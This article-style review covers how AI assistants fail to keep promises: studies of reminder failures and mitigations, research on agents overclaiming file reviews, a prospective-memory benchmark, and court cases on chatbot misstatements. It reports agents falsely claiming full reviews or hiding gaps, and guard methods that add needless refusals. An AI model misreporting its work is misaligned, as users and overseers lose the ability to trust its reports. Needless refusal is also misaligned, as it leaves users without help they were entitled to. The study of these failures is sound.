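|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruction card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Telling an assistant the facts has almost no downside and is worth doing when it has no tools, though a quarter of replies still fail. It doesn't help an assistant that has a scheduler, because being told that it won't run tomorrow doesn't make it set the reminder today. The instruction card works well for an assistant without tools. With a scheduler, the card prevents four failures per hundred replies but adds about nine needless refusals per hundred requests the assistant could have served, so some users would have to set reminders themselves.

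Checking and rewriting replies has the best results here, although needless refusals rose by 5 points when the researchers used it on assistants with a memory tool. It also requires an extra check of every reply and corrects only the wording. The rewritten reply admits that there is no reminder, so the user can set an alarm, but the assistant still hasn't used the scheduler. A guard that sent the model back to make the missing scheduler call might serve users better, though Tang and colleagues did not test one.

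### Reporting work that never happened

Agents also make false reports after long jobs, when users have more to check. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough for each model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's log. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs.

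Missing a file is a failure of diligence, but the agent could still have reported the gap. In 52.8 percent of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs in which the agent misled the user in one of these ways ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to hide anything and included a request to report how they had scoped the review.

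In these runs, an agent's claim to have reviewed every file was weak evidence that it had. Agents reviewed every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if they had claimed a full review in all 366 complete runs, only 47 percent of such claims would have been true.

The false claims also hid faults that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of these faults, while agents that had covered every file missed 32 percent. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77 percent, but their users would have known to look again.

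The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates shouldn't be applied to every job an agent does. The difficulty may also explain why GPT-6.1 Sol never made a false claim in Tang's short exchanges while the GPT-5.6 models often did on these tasks, since a false claim saves an agent far more work on a long review than on a reminder. The comparison is loose because the models differ.

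When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to helper agents, more of the reviews were complete. But each model still failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of its incomplete reviews.

### Acting at the right moment

An agent can have the right tools and an accurate record of what it promised, and still fail to act when the time comes. Psychologists call the ability to remember to act at the right time prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests it in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent has to continue an everyday activity and decide whether any pending task is due. A task might be to take medicine at 21:00 or to book an appointment once a slot opens. Some tasks change or get cancelled during the week, and the agent can see some cues only if it chooses to check its email or another source.

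Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups and scored them on F1, which penalises both missed tasks and unnecessary actions. The best score they report is 65.1 percent, about what an agent would get if it did 65 of 100 tasks on time and also did 35 things that weren't due.

That score came from a set-up in which agents could turn on regular nudges to check for news. The set-up in which agents kept a written to-do list came second, at 62.8 percent, and led to the fewest unnecessary actions among the competitive set-ups. Automatic nudges every 30 simulated minutes helped most with tasks whose cue was hidden in a source other than the clock, but agents still caught only 15.8 percent of these. They also took so many unnecessary actions that the overall score fell to 57.8 percent.

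The problem seems to be acting without a reminder rather than storing information. *TriggerBench* (2026) reports that models can retrieve a stored fact almost perfectly from a text of 100,000 tokens (very roughly 75,000 words) when asked, but their performance drops sharply when they have to act on a stored intention unprompted. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a method, PRO-MEMORY, for such tasks and uses PM-Bench as one of its two tests.

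An assistant can avoid most of this difficulty when a promise is tied to a clock time by scheduling a reminder, which ordinary software then triggers. A promise like "I'll tell you when a slot opens" is harder to keep because something has to keep checking for one. Users should probably be more cautious about promises of that kind, even from an assistant that is good with reminders.

### Whether training can help

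Smyth and Shin both suspect that training teaches agents to sound as though they have done the job. If a grader sees only the final answer, a convincing false claim to have finished the work can score as high as finishing it, and admitting that the work is unfinished may score lower. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions. It trained the model on impossible tasks, rewarded it for admitting failure, and reported that this reduced the false claims.

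The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 94 percent of their incomplete reviews misled the user. This suggests that honesty about impossible tasks may not extend to possible but tedious ones, like those Smyth and colleagues used. The training may still have helped, but they couldn't tell because they had no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. They also cite research in which standard safety training removed misbehaviour from chat-style tests but not from tests where the model worked as an agent.

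Shin fine-tuned two small models, training them further on examples. They became better at choosing the tool the user had asked for, but no better at finishing the procedure. This was a pilot with only 24 sessions.

A more direct approach is to give the grader the log and reward agents whose reports match it. Smyth and colleagues argue that developers should at least measure this match separately from how well the agent did the task. Developers who reward promise-keeping would also need to count needless refusals, as Tang and colleagues do, because an agent can have a perfect record by never promising anything.

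## What deployed systems have promised, and who was held to it

When a company's chatbot misinforms a customer, either the company or the customer bears the loss. A tribunal in Canada and courts in China and Germany have each ruled on such a case. The company won only the Chinese case, which was also the only one in which the chatbot's words took the form of a promise.

### The Air Canada refund

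Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

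In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The page with the correct information did not help Air Canada either, because customers had no reason to think that one part of the site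 was more reliable than another.

The tribunal compensated Moffatt for being misled rather than enforcing a promise. It asked what position Moffatt would have been in if the chatbot had not been misleading, and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. Someone enforcing a promise doesn't normally have to show that they would otherwise have acted differently, but under the tribunal's approach, a customer who read the same words and would have bought the same tickets anyway might have received nothing.

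A negligence claim also fails if the company took reasonable care. Air Canada made little attempt to show that it had. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without supplying a copy. A company that prepared its case more thoroughly might have a better chance.

Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20.

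### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose Chinese chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the campuses. When he objected, it insisted it was right. It then told him, in City News Service's translation, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". After Liang showed it the university's own admissions information, it admitted the mistake and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

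A guarantee like this is evidence of reliability only if somebody has to pay when the answer is wrong. The court decided that nobody had to, so the chatbot's offer was not evidence that its answers were reliable.

*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报, sets out the court's reasons. An AI is not a person in law, so it cannot make a binding declaration of its own or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to set or communicate any offer of compensation. Neither common opinion nor commercial practice gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise. The company had also never indicated that it was willing to be bound by the chatbot's output.

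This looks like one of Löhr's responsibility gaps, but the court found that no legally effective promise had been made, and it did not hold the chatbot responsible.

Liang also lost on negligence. The court held that generative AI is a service rather than a product, so a claimant has to prove fault. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the judges thought strict liability would burden providers too heavily and hold back innovation. They also thought no provider could check every answer. The company had displayed notices that the model's answers might be wrong, and had used the industry's usual methods for making them more accurate, such as having the model look up documents before answering.

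Liang's case was a weak test of whether such promises bind anyone. He already thought the chatbot was wrong when it made the promise, and he could not prove that the false information had caused him any loss. The court found that the information had not materially affected his decision about where to apply. A user who gave something up because of a more believable promise would have a stronger claim, at least on reliance and loss.

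CTILS reports that the court also expects providers of health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship to meet higher technical standards and take special steps to protect users. The court did not have to decide what those steps were. CTILS considers it an open question what providers would owe to users who suffer mental harm, especially children, old people and other vulnerable people.

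### Two doctors and a chatbot

The German case concerned a beauty clinic whose managing directors, both doctors, appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In reply to a question on 3 April 2025, the clinic's chatbot said that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked two further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments". Each answer ended by offering an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles don't exist.

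A consumer association sued under the law against misleading commercial practices, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour in May 2026. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment. The clinic argued that the chatbot produced its answers autonomously, from probabilities, and that its training texts contained nothing false about the directors. The court held that this would make no difference even if true, because the clinic had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and had enough control over it for its answers to count as the clinic's own conduct.

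The court cited the clinic's response to the complaint as evidence of that control. The clinic had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt* (medical specialist), and added a filter to keep the word out of the answers.

This evidence is weaker than the court suggests. Blocking one word after somebody has found the problem is much easier than anticipating every false statement a chatbot might make. The filter probably also stops the chatbot from truthfully naming any real specialists on the staff, much as a strict instruction card makes an assistant refuse to set reminders it could have set.

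The court's alternative argument was better. People considering cosmetic surgery care a great deal about their doctor's qualifications, so the clinic should have expected the question and tested the answer before putting the chatbot online. The same reasoning would cover many of the assurances that people rely on, because an airline can expect questions about refunds and the developer of an assistant can expect requests for reminders.

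The judges left open whether a company is also responsible for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions. Liang's chatbot made its promise during an argument, so a German court might have treated his case differently too.

The court in Hamm ordered the clinic not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. No patient received compensation. The court permitted an appeal, and Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, noted in June that the judgment was not yet final.

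Later in May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, took a similar view of the AI summaries that appear above search results. It held that the summaries are the search company's own content, so the company is directly liable if they contain false claims about a business.

### What users are supposed to know

The Chinese and German judges had different views of the ordinary user. The Hamm court found no support for the clinic's argument that people know chatbots make mistakes and therefore check what they say. It thought many people put particular trust in a computer's answer because they expect machines to make fewer mistakes than people, and added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots. The Hangzhou court thought Liang should not have relied on what he read. One of its judges told 浙江法治报 that the public should use these systems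 as aids to writing and searching, and never treat them as authorities.

The two courts were partly answering different questions. The Hamm judges had to decide what customers were likely to believe, while the Hangzhou judges had to decide what Liang was entitled to believe. The experiments mostly support the Hamm court, since people usually relied on answers that sounded sure. They don't settle what Liang was entitled to believe, because relying on a confident answer can be a mistake even when most people do it.

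The setting also affects how believable a chatbot's promise is. An airline's chatbot is an obvious place to ask about the airline's fares, and a refund within 90 days sounds like an ordinary policy. Few people would expect a software company to pay 100,000 yuan because its general-purpose chatbot made a mistake about a university.

The notices that helped the Chinese company may do little for its users. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people became more careful when the system expressed doubt in the first person, within the answer itself. The company's warnings were on the welcome page, in the user agreement and elsewhere on the screen, and were the same whether an answer was right or wrong. A permanent warning can therefore protect a company from liability without helping users see which answers to doubt. The chatbot also contradicted the warning by offering money to anyone who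 caught it in a mistake.

### When a chatbot makes an offer

Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* describes how a Toronto BMW dealer's price-negotiating chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for a car. The dealer withdrew the offer, then agreed to honour it after the broadcaster CBC got in touch. The case shows that publicity can lead a company to keep a chatbot's promise, but it set no legal precedent because no court was involved.

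Jalopnik also quotes an account in which Air Canada itself argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In the decision, those words are the tribunal's description of what the airline's argument amounted to. The airline put the chatbot in the same category as its human employees, which is a little less strange than the argument it is known for, but legally no better, because companies are responsible for what their employees do.

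American lawyers might approach the dealer's offer through the law of agency, which *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies to customer-service chatbots. The article distinguishes actual authority, which is what the company has allowed the chatbot to do, from apparent authority, which depends on what the company has led customers to believe the chatbot can do. A company that gives a chatbot its brand and an official role in customer service gives people reason to rely on what the chatbot tells them. On this test, the car's owner has a good case, because a dealer's chatbot made a plausible offer for a used car. Liang would probably still lose, because nothing the company did suggested that its app could give away 100,000 yuan.

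No American court seems to have applied this to a case like Moffatt's as of mid-June 2026, when DLA Piper looked for one. The closest lawsuits it found allege that chatbots practised medicine or law without a licence. Others concern defamation or harm to users' mental health.

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on contracts that machines make (UN Information Service, 2024). A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under the published text, a contract is not invalid just because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as that of whoever uses the system for that purpose. That person cannot disown the action just because the result was unexpected.

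An optional article adds an exception for cases where the machine does something its user could not reasonably have expected, and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The other party then cannot rely on what the machine did. A dealer would still be bound by an offer that was somewhat too generous, because the customer could not tell that anything had gone wrong, but a customer who talked the dealer's chatbot into selling a new car for one dollar could not hold the dealer to it.

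This rule seems sensible because it protects people who believe a plausible promise without rewarding those who extract an absurd one. The company also bears the losses from plausible mistakes, which it can do more than its customers to prevent. But the rule covers only systems that someone uses to make or carry out contracts, so it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that happens to make an offer in conversation.

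### Blaming the machine

Lawmakers have started to rule out the defence that Löhr would allow a company when nobody there could control or predict its machine. A California statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm".

The statute removes one defense, but it doesn't create a right to compensation. A claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and Liang would have failed in California too if he could not show any loss. Defendants may still present evidence that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly at fault. Evidence about foreseeability could bring back some of Löhr's argument, because a company that cannot claim the machine acted alone may still be able to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

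DLA Piper thinks the Canadian and German decisions may be early signs of a trend towards holding companies effectively strictly liable for what their chatbots say on their own websites. That description fits the German decision, Hamm, better than the Canadian one, *Moffatt*. The German court said its result did not depend on a breach of a duty to check the chatbot, which it discussed only as an alternative. The Canadian tribunal had to find that Air Canada had been careless, but it inferred this from little more than the chatbot's error and the airline's failure to explain what care it took, so the practical difference may be small.

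The table shows how these approaches might treat a user whose assistant said "I'll remind you tomorrow" and who then had to pay a late fee on the rent. The answers are guesses, because no court appears to have decided such a case.

| Approach | What would matter most | Would the user recover the late fee? |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Whether relying on the assistant was reasonable and the company was careless | Probably, if the company presents the assistant as a tool for such tasks |
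| Hangzhou | Whether the company gave clear warnings and used the industry's usual safeguards | Probably not |
| Hamm | Whether the statement could mislead consumers into a commercial decision | No, though a court might forbid the company to let the assistant say it again |
| UNCITRAL model law | Whether the reminder was part of carrying out a contract | Perhaps, if the user pays for a service that includes reminders |
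| California statute | Whether some other law already entitles the user to compensation | It would only stop the company from blaming the assistant |

The user would have the best chance if the company had advertised reminders but the assistant had no scheduler. The company would then know that the assistant could not keep its promises to remind the user, and could hardly claim to have taken reasonable care.

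### Whether it pays to refuse

The *Moffatt* award shows how little a company may risk by refusing to honour what its chatbot said. Air Canada could have settled the claim for about $651, and losing cost it $812. At those amounts, refusing every such claim and paying only the customers who went to the tribunal would be cheaper than settling, unless more than four in five customers went. This ignores staff time and bad publicity, and the publicity in this case must have cost the airline far more than the $161 difference.

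Moffatt kept a screenshot of the conversation, wrote to the airline for months, and waited 15 months from the flight to the decision. Most customers would not do all that. Compensation costs a company roughly what it would have owed anyway, so it deters companies only if nearly everyone claims.

Public penalties can make up for this. Once the Hamm order takes effect, the maximum fine would make each false claim cost the clinic €250 on average, even if someone noticed only one in a thousand. But the fine applies only if the clinic repeats claims the court has forbidden. For the original false statements, the clinic owed €260 and the costs of the lawsuit.

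These cases also can't be used to estimate how often chatbots mislead people, because nobody knows what fraction of misled customers get as far as a ruling. If it is one in a thousand, three rulings imply about 3,000 misled customers, and if it is one in a million, they imply three million. The cases that reach a court or a newspaper are also unusual, in that they tend to involve a saved conversation, a persistent customer and a plainly false statement. Someone who misses a reminder, by contrast, may never find out that the assistant did not set one.

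The records show that the customer bears the loss at first. Moffatt paid the full fare and the dealer's customer lost the offer, and nothing changed for either until a tribunal or a journalist intervened. A company can correct a chatbot's mistake as soon as it learns of it, or wait to see whether the customer gives up.

### What companies have to tell their customers

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, tries to prevent such disputes by telling businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers. This is guidance on existing law, not a ruling, but it leaves a British company little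 room to argue, as Air Canada did, that it isn't responsible for what its chatbot says.

The CMA expects companies to test an agent before they deploy it, have people check its work regularly, and act quickly when something goes wrong. In one of the CMA's examples, an agent that processes refunds doesn't always apply the company's extended returns policy. Someone with suitable experience should be reading the agent's exchanges with customers and correct its instructions as soon as they notice the problem. In February 2023, nearly three months after Moffatt applied for the refund that Air Canada's chatbot had described, an employee said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

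The CMA says that a business should tell customers they are dealing with an AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. That condition is easy to meet, since people in the experiments by Dvorak and colleagues were less trusting when they knew that ChatGPT was making the decision. A company that stays silent because customers trust people more expects disclosure to affect their decisions, so by the CMA's standard it should tell them.

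The Chinese court's rules on disclosure concern accuracy more than identity. Providers must say prominently that an AI generated the content and that it may be wrong. They must also give a specific and timely warning when a professional question involves someone's safety or property. This warning could help users more than a permanent notice because it would appear when they were about to rely on the answer.

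Telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't tell them what the machine can do. Moffatt apparently knew that the chatbot was not an employee, and was misled anyway. In its guidance, the CMA partly addresses this by also telling businesses not to overstate what an AI can do. An assistant that offers to send reminders but has no scheduler overstates what it can do, even if it is labelled as AI.
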